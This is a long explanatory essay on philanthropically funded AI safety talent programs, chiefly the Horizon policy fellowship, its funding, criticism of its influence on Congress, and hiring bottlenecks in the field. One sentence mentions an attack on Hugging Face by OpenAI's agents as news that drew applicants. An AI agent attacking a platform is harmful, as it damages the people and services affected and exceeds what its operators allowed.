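The idea came from Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist who had helped start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank funded mostly by Open Philanthropy. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalled hiring for CSET in 2019 and meeting many people who knew the technology well but had no policy experience. Hiring them felt risky, and it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He tried to advise the technical people, but there were few programs he could send them to.

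Zwetsloot had never run a nonprofit and had no charity that could receive the money, so Open Philanthropy incubated the program. Open Philanthropy took applications until September 15, 2021, from people interested in the long-term effects of AI, biotechnology and related technologies, and expected most of them to be new to policy. They could apply to work in the executive branch, in Congress or at a think tank.

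Fellows bound for think tanks and federal agencies trained about seven hours a week for eight weeks, and then had two months to find a host. Those bound for Congress were to move to Washington for three weeks of full-time training with a partner organization, followed by three weeks of interviews. Anyone who did not find a host had to leave the program. Open Philanthropy thought this would rarely happen, because similar programs had more interested offices than fellows. TechCongress, which places technologists in Congress, had received seven offers for each fellow in 2020. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) had 100 offices interested in its 30 congressional fellows in 2019.

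In January 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside $2,869,940 for the first cohort, a figure that Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* confirms. The money went to fellows, to some of their hosts and to the cost of running the program. There were 15 fellows:

| Type of host | Fellows | Where they worked |
|---|---|---|
| Think tanks and other nonprofits | 10 | Brookings, the Carnegie Endowment and the Center for Health Security (two each); four others, including CSET (one each) |
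| Executive branch | 3 | Defense Department, health department, cybersecurity agency |
| Congress | 2 | Senator Martin Heinrich's office; a Senate Commerce subcommittee |

Two-thirds of the first cohort did not work in government. The grant comes to about $191,000 per fellow, more than three times the roughly $57,000 that a place at MATS cost at the time, mainly because it had to cover up to a year of full-time salary. Open Philanthropy recorded the grant under its AI and biosecurity programs, so the capacity-building team's totals probably do not include it.

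### Who has paid for Horizon

Zwetsloot had always planned to move the program into an organization of its own, with Open Philanthropy as one donor among several. He launched Horizon in 2022, with Open Philanthropy's help. Tax filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* show these grants to it:

| Year | Donor | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $6,451,344 |
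| 2022 | Open Philanthropy Action Fund | $100,000 |
| 2023 | Good Ventures | $11,837,990 |
| 2023 | Three smaller donors | $140,000 |
| 2024 | National Philanthropic Trust | $7,527,232 |
| 2024 | Vanguard Charitable | $3,398,603 |
| 2024 | Five smaller donors | $619,741 |

Good Ventures and the Action Fund together gave about 40 percent of the $30.1 million. Their real share may be higher, because another 58 percent came from three large charities that manage donor-advised funds. Donors to these funds recommend where their money should go, but the public filing names only the charity. Zwetsloot has said that Open Philanthropy made "launch grants" to Horizon, and the payment from the Silicon Valley foundation arrived in the year Horizon was launched. If that money also came from Open Philanthropy, its share would be about 61 percent. This is only a guess, since many wealthy people in the technology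 industry use the same foundation.

In October 2023 Zwetsloot told reporters that Horizon now operated independently, but did not say how much of its money still came from its first funder. According to the filings, Good Ventures gave about 99 percent of the grants recorded for that year. The filings show no Good Ventures grants in 2024, but Horizon may not have needed more money yet, because the $11.8 million it had already received was more than four times the $2.66 million it spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit.

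Horizon has a written policy of working independently of its donors and refuses money from anyone who appears to want particular policy outcomes. According to fundsforNGOs, a site for grant seekers, it also takes no government or corporate money.

### A placement, step by step

Horizon's call for its 2027 cohort describes the current process. Binghamton University shared the call with students in *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*.

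1. **Selection.** Applicants had until August 30, 2026. They answer written questions, and Horizon then interviews them, checks references and pays them to do a short work test. It planned to make most offers by the end of November. Applicants need to know a technology well, but coursework or serious self-study can be enough, and they do not need policy experience.
2. **Training.** From January to March, fellows learn remotely and part time how the federal government works and how to write memos, so they can keep their jobs. They finish with a weekend in Washington, where they meet people who work on technology policy.
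3. **Matching.** In April and May, fellows decide which offices to approach. Horizon introduces them, comments on their applications and prepares them for interviews. Most get several offers.
4. **Placement.** Fellows usually start in the summer. Junior fellows, who can only go to think tanks, stay for six months and the others for twelve. Either may get a second term.

Horizon pays the fellow's salary, and the host supervises the fellow and assigns the work. Some fellows change hosts. Brian O'Neil, for example, was due to begin at the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, and then move to the executive branch, according to Georgetown University's *Horizon Fellow Brian O'Neil ('25) Enters the Policy World*.

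| Base salary per year | Junior fellow | Fellow | Senior fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | $70,000 | $105,000 | not offered |
| 2026 cohort | $75,000 | $113,000 | not offered |
| 2027 cohort | $78,000 | $130,000 | $190,000 or more |

The 2026 salaries come from *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, a listing on the effective altruism movement's website. Fellows in the 2027 cohort also get $17,000 in place of benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving. A standard fellow can receive as much as $153,000 in the first year, not counting Horizon's staff and training costs.

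In 2023 Zwetsloot explained that he tried to pay enough that people would not turn down the fellowship over salary, but not so much that it attracted people who would never work for a government salary. Horizon has since raised the standard salary by almost a quarter and junior pay by 11 percent. The new senior grade, for people with at least 12 years' experience, pays more than the $175,000 that Horizon paid each of its two leaders in 2024, according to Grantable. Experienced engineers may not accept less, but with the higher pay more of them may leave government when the fellowship ends.

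Journalists usually cite the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 as the law that allows a nonprofit to pay people who work in the federal government. The House and Senate also set their own ethics rules for people who work in their offices but are paid by someone else. The critics quoted below argued that such arrangements should not be allowed, or that the public should know more about them, but none accused Horizon of breaking these rules.

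### How many fellows stay in policy

Horizon's claims about its alumni have changed slightly over time, and so has what it counts:

| Who made the claim, and when | Claim | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Founders Pledge, probably 2024 | 100% of those who finished | Staying in policy and public service roles |
| Horizon, 2025 | 100% of alumni | Full-time policy and public service jobs, or graduate programs |
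| Horizon, 2026 | Over 90% of alumni | Full-time roles in policy and government |
| Horizon, end of 2025 | Over 150 people | Moving into technology policy through any Horizon program |
| TechCongress, 2026 | Two-thirds of graduates | Moving into public service or nonprofits |

A copy of the 2025 call on the job site Rise lists the Pardee RAND Graduate School among the places alumni had gone. So alumni who returned to university counted as successes in 2025 but may not have in 2026. That could explain the drop from 100 percent, or some alumni may have left for companies. Horizon's claimed rate of finding hosts also fell, from 100 percent for the 2026 cohort to "nearly 100%" a year later, so at least one person probably failed to find one.

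Horizon does not say how many alumni either percentage is based on. In 2026 it counted more than 100 fellows and alumni together. If 60 of them were alumni, "over 90 percent" would mean that no more than five had left policy, which would still be impressive. The figure of 150 that Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* quotes from Horizon's review of 2025 is much larger because it covers all of Horizon's programs.

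Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* is the closest thing to an outside evaluation. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, interviewed several current and former fellows and other people in Washington. By then Horizon had placed more than 50 fellows. All the fellows interviewed said that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence, but still recommended Horizon to donors. Its 100 percent figure probably came from Horizon.

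The gap between Horizon's 90 percent and TechCongress's two-thirds does not show that Horizon's program works better. TechCongress has been placing people for more than a decade, so its earlier graduates have had much longer to return to industry. Horizon also tries to choose people who already want a career in government, and they are likely to stay. Before Horizon accepted him, O'Neil had already gone to Georgetown for a master's degree in biological threats because he wanted to move toward policy.

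The cost of changing one career depends on how many fellows would have entered policy without the fellowship. Suppose all 15 members of the first cohort stayed in policy. If five would have entered it anyway, Open Philanthropy paid about $287,000 for each career it changed, and if ten would have, it paid about $574,000. Unlike most courses, the fellowship also pays for up to two years of useful work from each person, whatever they do afterwards.

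### The Career Accelerator and faster placements

Horizon also helps people who do not want a fellowship or cannot get one. Its online Career Accelerator runs from September 2026 to May 2027 and offers participants a mentor from Horizon's network, advice on applications, introductions to hiring managers and a few weeks of optional training. It is open to both undergraduates looking for an internship in Congress and mid-career professionals. The La Follette School's notice for the program, *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)*, sets no minimum for education or work experience.

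Participants can ask for up to $100,000 to cover unpaid or low-paid policy work, courses or a move to Washington. In 2025 the limit was $50,000, and Horizon did not pay for tuition, lobbying or campaign work, according to a copy of its rules on Rise. The money serves much the same purpose as Coefficient Giving's grants for career changes. Participants also get a mentor and an adviser, which should help with the lack of supervision that makes those grants risky.

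In 2026, Horizon started an AI Rapid Response Fellowship for people who already have relevant experience. According to Opportunity Desk, it places them in executive branch offices as soon as possible to work on AI security. It does less than the original fellowship to bring new people into policy.

### The Politico article

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through Horizon, for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was preparing AI legislation with Senators Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each of whom had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to get a license to work on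 advanced AI.

Tim Stretton, of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, called this a conflict of interest. He thought fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has policy interests, or draft laws that could benefit its backers. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Dustin Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants, sat on Anthropic's board. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought licensing would protect the companies already in the lead.

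The financial part of the complaint is the weaker one. Moskovitz promised to give any profits from Anthropic to his philanthropy, and Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden the richest companies and spare their smaller rivals. It was also uncertain whether licensing would enrich the companies close to Open Philanthropy, and they disagreed about it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked Congress for licensing, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had publicly opposed it.

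The complaint about ideas is stronger, because Open Philanthropy did want Washington to pay more attention to catastrophic risks. Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had co-written the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, feared that this would leave less time to address bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Venkatasubramanian said that Congress might deal with AI only once before losing interest. If so, even well-informed advice about distant risks could draw attention away from other problems.

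Zwetsloot answered that the fellowship did not pursue policy goals and that Horizon did not send fellows to particular offices or screen applicants for their beliefs about AI. Politico had found a document, last updated by Open Philanthropy in August 2022, that said the program would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It also said that the program valued ideological diversity and did not expect fellows to share a worldview. The two statements are compatible, since someone can be interested in a risk and think it exaggerated. Still, a program that looks for this interest will get more people who take the risk seriously than one that looks only for knowledge of AI.

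Levine also said that Open Philanthropy played no active part in choosing, training or placing even the first fellows, because Zwetsloot's team did that work as consultants. Zwetsloot agrees that he ran the program independently. But Open Philanthropy had advertised the program under its own name, offered to introduce fellows to hiring managers and reserved a say in whether a fellow stayed for a second term. People in the host offices could reasonably have thought they were dealing with Open Philanthropy.

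Most of the offices that answered Politico stressed that they were in charge:

- Heinrich's spokesperson said that the senator decided his own policy, and that the fellow always worked under senior staff.
- Young's office said that its fellow mainly worked on biotechnology and had little to do with AI policy.
- The House Science Committee said that its fellow worked under its policy staff to advance the committee's own priorities.
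- Blumenthal's office said that he made his own decisions, but would not say whether the fellow was helping with the licensing plan.

These replies are probably true, but they only partly answer the critics. An office takes a fellow because nobody else there knows the subject well, so the people supervising the fellow's first draft of a bill may struggle to notice what it leaves out.

David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, objected mainly to the lack of disclosure. He thought that paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide where they came from, and compared it to a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy staff through a foundation. Fortune (2023) went further and called Open Philanthropy's influence covert, which is too strong, because Politico had found many of the fellows on Horizon's own website. The donors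 are much harder to identify. More than half of Horizon's recorded grants come through donor-advised funds, so an office cannot learn from the filings who is paying its fellow.

### The same complaint from the right

In 2025, after Republicans had taken control of Congress and the White House, the conservative Washington Examiner published *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The article expressed less concern about licensing than about export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips to China and which many effective altruists support. The Examiner found that Horizon had placed fellows in the offices of nine Republican members of Congress and six Democrats. Hosts outside government included the conservative Heritage Foundation.

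That mix is some evidence against the idea that Horizon works for one political side. Horizon said its fellows and donors came from across the ideological spectrum. Someone close to Horizon told the Examiner that the fellows disagreed about effective altruism and export controls, and some fellows have published essays criticizing predictions of an AI catastrophe. But people in both parties can worry about catastrophic risks, so a balance between the parties does not prove a balance of views about AI.

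### Older fellowships on the same model

Zwetsloot and Levine both pointed out that other groups pay for people to work in Congress. TechCongress is the closest comparison. Travis Moore founded it because, as a House staffer, he had struggled with technology questions and could not find experts to ask. He modeled it on the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's Health Policy Fellows program, in which medical professionals spend a year on Capitol Hill. TechCongress has placed 140 people, including 16 in 2026, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026).

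Horizon did not invent the practice, and Congress has long accepted it. A health foundation that pays for health advisers also has an interest in its subject, so Stretton's rule would be hard to apply to Horizon alone. Horizon differs mostly in where its money came from. Its first funder had a definite and disputed view of which AI risks matter most. That funder also supported think tanks that advised the same lawmakers, so a fellow and an outside expert who seem to agree independently may have the same donor.

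Defenders also argue that without fellows, congressional offices may get more of their information from the companies they are supposed to regulate. Congress once had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 reports before lawmakers abolished it in the 1990s. Companies have filled much of the gap. In 2025 Meta spent $26 million on lobbying and Google $16.5 million, though not all of it on AI, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*.

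Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute thinks privately funded fellowships do good overall, particularly when technical people stay in government. But he asks why Congress relies on outsiders for something it could pay for itself. A new version of the abolished office might cost about $100 million a year. Zwetsloot agrees that fellowships are not a long-term solution and has said he hopes they will one day be unnecessary.

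Congress has made little progress toward that. Irwin (2026) reported in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* that in October 2026 no House member appeared to employ anyone in their own office to work only on AI. Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to hire the first.

### Have fellows changed policy?

Fellows have done useful work. One helped run the health department's program of free COVID tests and masks, in a new office that Zwetsloot thought might otherwise have struggled to find staff. Another worked for the Senate Commerce Committee on policy connected with the CHIPS and Science Act, which includes provisions on AI research, and the committee then hired that fellow full time. The hiring is good evidence that the committee valued the work, but little evidence of whether the policy would have been different without the fellow.

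The strongest suggestion of influence on policy concerns chips. Horizon's own profiles describe one fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee who supported export controls, and another who researched them at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. In August 2025, Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the best chips. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defense bill. Banks's office did not reply when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the act.

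Even if the fellow did help, Banks had reasons of his own. Many Republicans who worry about China want export controls for military reasons, and an office already planning such a bill has the most use for a fellow who understands chips. Politico's list of senators has the same problem. Heinrich, Rounds and Young may have led on AI because they had fellows, or they may have wanted fellows because they were leading on AI. Comparing offices with and without fellows would separate these explanations only if the offices had been equally interested to begin with.

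A fellow's influence also depends on the office they join. Victoria Houed, a TechCongress fellow, had hoped to work on consumer protection but went to the office of the Speaker of the House, where she helped write an antitrust report on digital markets. She said that good ideas mattered less in Congress than seniority, committee seats and leadership posts. By that account, a fellow in a powerful office can have a lot of influence, but mostly in directions the office already favors.

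The licensing plan that alarmed critics in Politico's article has not become law. In June 2026, almost three years after the article, two members of the House released a draft framework for the most advanced models, and Congress was still deciding what kind of AI law it wanted.

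## What the programs built together, and where people get stuck

A Horizon fellow costs nearly 700 times as much as a member of a student reading group, mostly because the fellow gets a year's salary. The other programs fall in between. Several figures below are estimates from grants and published head counts. The cost for university groups assumes that a group the size of Georgia Tech's gets $47,500 a year, the average that Kairos's budget would allow.

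| Program | Who it reaches | People per year | Cost per person | Share admitted | Best evidence of results | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC and ESPR | High school students | about 40 at ESPR | about $4,250 in 2017 | unknown | a few mentions in the 2023 survey | SPARC got an exit grant in 2024 |
| Atlas | Ages 14–19 | 111 in 2022 | about $77,000 | about one finalist in five | anonymous surveys of fellows | closed in 2023 |
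| University groups | Students | 169 at Georgia Tech | about $280 | 47% at Georgia Tech | surveys of people already in the field | passed to Kairos in 2025 |
| 80,000 Hours calls | Mostly ages 18–45 | 1,317 calls in 2024 | unknown | 14% | user surveys, reported placements | new work focused on AI since 2025 |
| BlueDot | Students and professionals | perhaps 5,000 | about $1,700 | 76% in 2022 | look-up of the whole 2022 class | growing |
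| ARENA | Mostly graduates and engineers | about 30 a round | about $12,000 | 9% | survey on the last day | growing |
| MATS | Undergraduates to mid-career | about 120 a cohort | $70,000–100,000 | 5.5% | partial alumni surveys | three cohorts a year since 2026 |
| Career grants | Any career stage | perhaps 20–75 | $30,000–100,000 | unknown | four chosen stories | still open |
| Horizon | Graduates to senior staff | 15 in the first cohort | about $191,000 | unknown | share of alumni still in policy | independent since 2022 |

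The funder reduced its support for the youngest people. Atlas closed, SPARC lost its grant and the undergraduate scholarship ended. Since the start of 2025, the largest grants have gone to programs whose best participants can start work fairly soon, with about $24 million to MATS, $26 million to BlueDot and $50 million to Kairos. Grant sizes have not closely matched the quality of the evidence. BlueDot's look-up of its 2022 class is the most informative result in the table, while the evidence for MATS and Horizon, the most expensive programs still running, consists of partial surveys or percentages given without the underlying counts.

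### How many people work on AI safety

In 2017 only a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI, according to 80,000 Hours. There were about 400 in 2022 and about 1,100 in September 2025. The 2025 total comes from adding up the estimated staff of 115 organizations. Grouped by employer, it looks roughly like this:

| Employer | People | Largest examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits, think tanks and start-ups | 680 | GovAI, METR, Goodfire |
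| University research groups | 180 | Cambridge, Stanford, Georgetown |
| Government bodies | 135 | UK AI Security Institute (75), European AI Office (50) |
| Leading AI companies | 110 | Anthropic (40), Google DeepMind (40), OpenAI (25) |

The total is probably too low because it leaves out most academics who do safety research but don't call it that, many Chinese institutes, Anthropic's policy staff, and recruiting organizations such as 80,000 Hours and BlueDot. It is too high in a few places, though. A researcher at one Cambridge center with 25 people on the list guessed that only a quarter of them worked on relevant subjects. In April 2026 Kairos estimated that there were a few thousand researchers and a few hundred people in other roles. A total in the low thousands is a reasonable guess for 2026.

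Claims about individual programs need checking against these totals. 80,000 Hours says nearly 1,000 of the people BlueDot has reached now have full-time AI safety roles, which would be almost the whole field by the 2025 count. Either the field is much larger than that count, or BlueDot defines an AI safety role more broadly.

The growth before 2022 is better evidence of the grants' effect, because ChatGPT had not yet made AI daily news. The number of people rose from about three dozen to 400 in five years, or roughly 60 percent a year. Growth then slowed to about 40 percent a year, although fast growth is easier from a small base.

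Since 2022 the general boom in AI has mattered more. Technical staff doubled, while policy and other nontechnical staff grew fivefold. The 135 government jobs in the table, about a fifth of the growth, are all at bodies founded in 2023 or 2024. Philanthropists did not create those jobs, but they had helped train some of the people who took them, such as Alexandra Souly.

Applications also rise when AI is in the news. SPAR, Kairos's remote research program, received 2,400 applications in one round and 6,000 six months later. Many applicants told Kairos (2026) that they had become interested because of recent events, such as Anthropic's Mythos model and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. 80,000 Hours accepts that the AI boom drove some of the growth, but thinks the field would have grown much less without active recruiting. That is plausible, since interested people still needed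 help becoming employable, but the funder's surveys can't show how much of the growth was due to recruiting.

### Where the funnel narrows

Fellowships have become much harder to get into. In summer 2022, the first time MATS took open applications, it accepted 33 percent of applicants. By summer 2025 it accepted 4.3 percent, or about 7 percent of those who finished every stage, according to figures in *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. MATS has also become more selective about mentors, accepting all of them in 2022 and 27 percent for the winter 2026 program.

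Many other fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants, according to Zurek's research for *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published work on hiring in the field. Yet several fellowships left places unfilled. Zurek suggests that programs refer strong rejected applicants to each other, which would cost little.

Applicants can spend many hours on applications that are rejected. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025) records 22 hours on a single MATS application that ended without an offer: four on the general form, 13 on questions from particular mentors, two on a coding test and three on a work test. If the 480 or so people whom MATS turned down at the last stage in summer 2026 had each spent that long, their total would exceed five years of full-time work. Some of them will apply again, as about 26 percent of that summer's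 applicants had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026).

The selection is also less precise than a 5 percent acceptance rate suggests. In the unsigned analysis of MATS admissions, all the application data combined explained 8 to 34 percent of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. The coding test predicted who got in but not who did well in the program. This is partly unavoidable, since admitted fellows had all scored well on the test. Still, MATS is probably rejecting many people who would have done as well as those it accepts.

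### What employers told MATS

People who finish a fellowship then need a job. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the staff they needed. John Teichman, who did the interviews, called his report a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. He spoke to fewer people in governance than in technical research.

His main finding was a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise others. Each can mentor only a few juniors well, so organizations with money to spare still turn good people away and look for candidates who need little supervision from the start. A trusted colleague's account of working with someone counts for more than credentials, interviews or even publications, and ordinary academic references count for very little.

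Fellowships matter so much partly because a fellow leaves with a mentor who can vouch for them. But several employers said three months is too short to tell whether a researcher can work independently or does well only under close supervision. Some preferred four-week work trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people.

In governance, many candidates with strong technical skills did not know how Congress differs from the executive branch or how agencies make rules. Employers thought people learn this best by working in government, and Horizon arranges such work. These jobs also require people to be based in Washington or Brussels, and Zurek notes that some require citizenship or a security clearance.

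MATS benefits if people believe that employers trust fellowship mentors, so that conclusion warrants some care. Its forecasts also lack a track record. When a reader asked how its similar 2024 report had held up, Teichman said MATS had not formally checked, though he thought the broad picture was still right.

### The jobs few people want

Employers have trouble finding qualified applicants for jobs outside research. Kairos and the Berkeley center Constellation reported in April 2026 that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a vacancy for a program manager or chief of staff may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom zero to five are qualified. 80,000 Hours gives the example of IAPS, a policy think tank whose fellowship drew thousands of applications, while only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run the fellowship.

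The training programs also favor research. Kairos and Constellation expected about 20 research fellowships to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, compared with about 300 in seven programs for journalists, founders, organizers and others. People have their own reasons to prefer research. 80,000 Hours says that the median technical role pays more, and that moving from research into field-building is easier than moving back. One of Bergal's readers proposed insuring people against that risk by paying $2,000 to $5,000 a month, for up to five years, to anyone who tried to start a field-building project, failed and could not find a decent job. This would cost at most $300,000 a person, and most people would need far less.

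Some readers doubted that qualified people were so rare. A manager at a think tank that covers dozens of subjects said a good program manager can learn a new field in two or three weeks. A Kairos staff member answered that managers in small organizations make strategic decisions every week, and newcomers often need months to make them well. Zurek wrote that there are people with field-building experience outside AI safety, but AI safety organizations have trouble finding them. A commenter answered that the organizations may be looking in the wrong places, since the environmental movement has decades of such experience and the Sierra Club has chapters in every American state.

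Both sides have a point. Kairos counts people as qualified only if they already know the field well, so part of the shortage comes from that requirement. Organizations could test whether it is necessary by hiring a few experienced managers from outside the field and checking how they are doing after six months.

### Grantmakers as the scarce resource

In 2026 Coefficient Giving said that a shortage of grantmakers was a major bottleneck. It told applicants that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. Without that hire, it said, the money would usually go unspent for another year. It had closed a call for proposals because it lacked staff, and it extended the job's deadline to May 24 because too few people had applied. Zurek cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants.

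The $30 million figure fairly describes the workload per grantmaker expected in 2026. Bergal's team of 11 is a third of the funder's AI grantmaking staff, so about 33 people gave away roughly $450 million in 2025, or $14 million each. Coefficient Giving expected around $1 billion for AI from Good Ventures in 2026, which is about $30 million each for the same 33 people. The figure probably overstates how much less money would be granted with one fewer hire, because colleagues would pick up some of the grants.

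A commenter who has made grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a smaller donor, said five organizations, including METR and MATS, could each use another $10 million. The fund brings people in for a month or two to give away millions, and the commenter asked why, if this works, Coefficient Giving can't do the same. The post's author answered that some of these organizations want other donors, that extra money for some would do less good than other grants, and that some are waiting for staff to look at them. Much of the new hires' time would also go to finding gaps, recruiting founders and helping to start organizations, which is slower work.

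The shortage is partly a choice, as some money is idle because Coefficient Giving prefers creating projects to giving more to existing ones. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in March that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because helping to create new organizations takes much more staff time per dollar at first. He thinks the extra work will eventually prove worthwhile, and he may be right.

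### Many entrants, few posts

A simple example shows how a shortage of supervisors can leave trained people without work. The 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows of 2026 include many people who do several programs in a row and others who go back to university, so suppose that 750 different people look for a first research job each year. Suppose also that employers can supervise 250 new juniors in the first year and 300 in the second, and that everyone who isn't hired keeps looking.

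| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 2 with twice as many new fellows | Year 2 with 40 more supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New job seekers | 750 | 750 | 1,500 | 750 |
| Still looking from year 1 | 0 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Junior posts | 250 | 300 | 300 | 420 |
| Share who get a post | 33% | 24% | 15% | 34% |

In this example, training twice as many people adds no jobs, while adding 40 supervisors who take three juniors each adds 120. The invented numbers exaggerate the problem, because some people who aren't hired would go to universities, companies or other careers, and a larger pool lets employers choose better people. But the result holds whenever a shortage of supervisors limits hiring. Soon after founding Apollo Research, Marius Hobbhahn similarly argued in *There should be more AI safety orgs* that a lot of talent was going unused because existing organizations were growing too slowly to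 absorb it, and that people should start new ones. New organizations help only if their founders can supervise juniors or hire someone who can.

### Complaints about the funnel's shape

The example also supports the most common complaint, that the programs produce too many beginners and too few experienced people. Zurek thinks new training programs are still worth starting if they aim at senior people or at gaps such as information security. AI companies asked for security skills in nearly half their vacancies on the 80,000 Hours job board, yet few programs teach them.

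Ryan Kidd of MATS disagrees with people who want to keep the field small. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, he recalls an influential 2022 memo which argued that mass recruitment would dilute the field's quality. He contrasts this with the leading AI companies, which then grew two- or threefold a year without apparent concern about dilution. The comparison is fair as far as ambition goes, but the companies could afford to hire experienced managers. Supporters of growth can also point out that beginners gain experience. Neel Nanda, once a student at ESPR, now mentors MATS fellows.

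Another complaint is that the field is concentrated in the San Francisco Bay Area and a few universities. Coefficient Giving's post about grantmakers listed four people whom its author's team had hired around the end of their studies, and a commenter noted that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. Another reader said that most fellowships and jobs are in the United States and Britain, and that the few programs open worldwide want technical people. Employers' reliance on personal references makes this worse, because someone in Nairobi has little chance to work with a person whom employers in Berkeley trust. Pay is also higher in the Bay Area. At Kairos, senior salaries there reach $270,000, while the base range stops at $195,000.

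SPAR is remote, and MATS pays for travel and housing and helps with visas. These measures help people who win a place, but not those who never hear of the programs.

Coefficient Giving also supports nearly every stage. A student could join a group paid for by Kairos, take a BlueDot course, go on to ARENA and MATS, and then work at a nonprofit, with Coefficient Giving providing most of the money at each step. Zurek thinks it supplies well over half of philanthropic spending on AI safety, and says that its constraints rule out whole categories of projects. People from the programs have also gone to work there, including Catherine Brewer, Max Nadeau and Julian Hazell, who has since moved to another foundation.

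But the funder does not choose the participants. Around 100 mentors rank MATS applicants, and student organizers choose their own members. Berger says that Coefficient Giving has no single theory of how to make AI go well, and he warns against treating grantees as subcontractors. Other donors are growing too. Longview Philanthropy, for example, went from four grantmakers to ten in a year. But the funder's plan to design organizations and then recruit founders for them will give its judgment more influence than it had when it mostly responded to applications.

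### Recruits who join AI companies

80,000 Hours has faced criticism for advertising jobs at OpenAI, and readers of Bergal's essay had a similar argument. One feared that capacity building sends people into work that makes AI more powerful and brings the danger closer. Another replied with Kidd's argument that safety could gain even if half the recruits did such work. If 10,000 people work on making AI more powerful and 1,000 on safety, a program that added 500 to each group would lower the ratio from 10 to 1 to 7 to 1.

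Among MATS alumni who work either on safety or on making AI more capable, far fewer than half do the latter. The same reader inferred from an earlier MATS survey that about three alumni worked on making AI more capable for every 100 in safety, or one in 34. MATS replied with a higher figure from longer-term data, one for every eight in safety, or one in nine.

Whether eight to one is a good ratio depends on how many safety researchers offset one person who speeds up AI. In its reply, MATS guessed that one new safety researcher offsets about 100 such people, or perhaps 10. By either guess, MATS does a great deal of good. Someone who thinks one excellent engineer at a leading company undoes the work of ten safety researchers would conclude MATS does harm. Neither side offered evidence for its number.

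One commenter questioned the categories, because research that makes today's models follow instructions reliably also helps companies sell them, while the problem of controlling much more capable systems remains unsolved. If three of every eight safety alumni did such research, counting them as speeding up AI instead would change the ratio to five to four.

Bergal answered that AI now attracts so much money and talent for other reasons that a few extra recruits can hardly speed it up. This is convincing for the industry as a whole, but safety teams are small enough for a few recruits to matter more. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested that all the people working on safety at such companies might fit on one transatlantic flight.

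AI companies hire experienced people away from the rest of the field. Berger says that some candidates for grantmaking jobs could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at an AI company, and consider that work about as useful as grantmaking. When experienced people leave nonprofits, the nonprofits lose possible supervisors. Some remain available to supervise part time, since MATS places fellows with Anthropic's alignment team, among others.

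### Automated research and the value of training juniors

AI systems may soon do much of the work that junior researchers do now. Some teams at leading companies told MATS that the way they work had changed completely in three years. Experienced engineers gained most because they could tell when AI-written code was badly designed. Juniors often accepted such code, and someone had to rewrite it later. Employers expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to run experiments and more people who can judge which experiments are worth running.

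In April 2026, Kairos and Constellation thought that each additional researcher was adding less than before, especially outside the top 10 percent, and that AI might automate safety research sooner than most other work. By September, Kairos was more eager to support people early in their careers, because its most promising participants were starting useful work much sooner than it had expected. Both views could be right if a small group is getting started faster while the average newcomer finds it harder to contribute. But these are the impressions of organizations that run training programs, and nobody appears to have compared junior hiring before and after employers adopted AI agents.

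Automation could also ease the shortage of supervisors, because juniors who give the coding to AI agents need less help with code. But a senior researcher still has to spend time telling them whether the question is worth asking, and might find it quicker to give the whole task to the agents. One of Bergal's readers feared that newcomers who fall behind the models will also lose the chance to learn, because mentors will gain nothing from working with them. The reader thought this applied much less to policy and communications.

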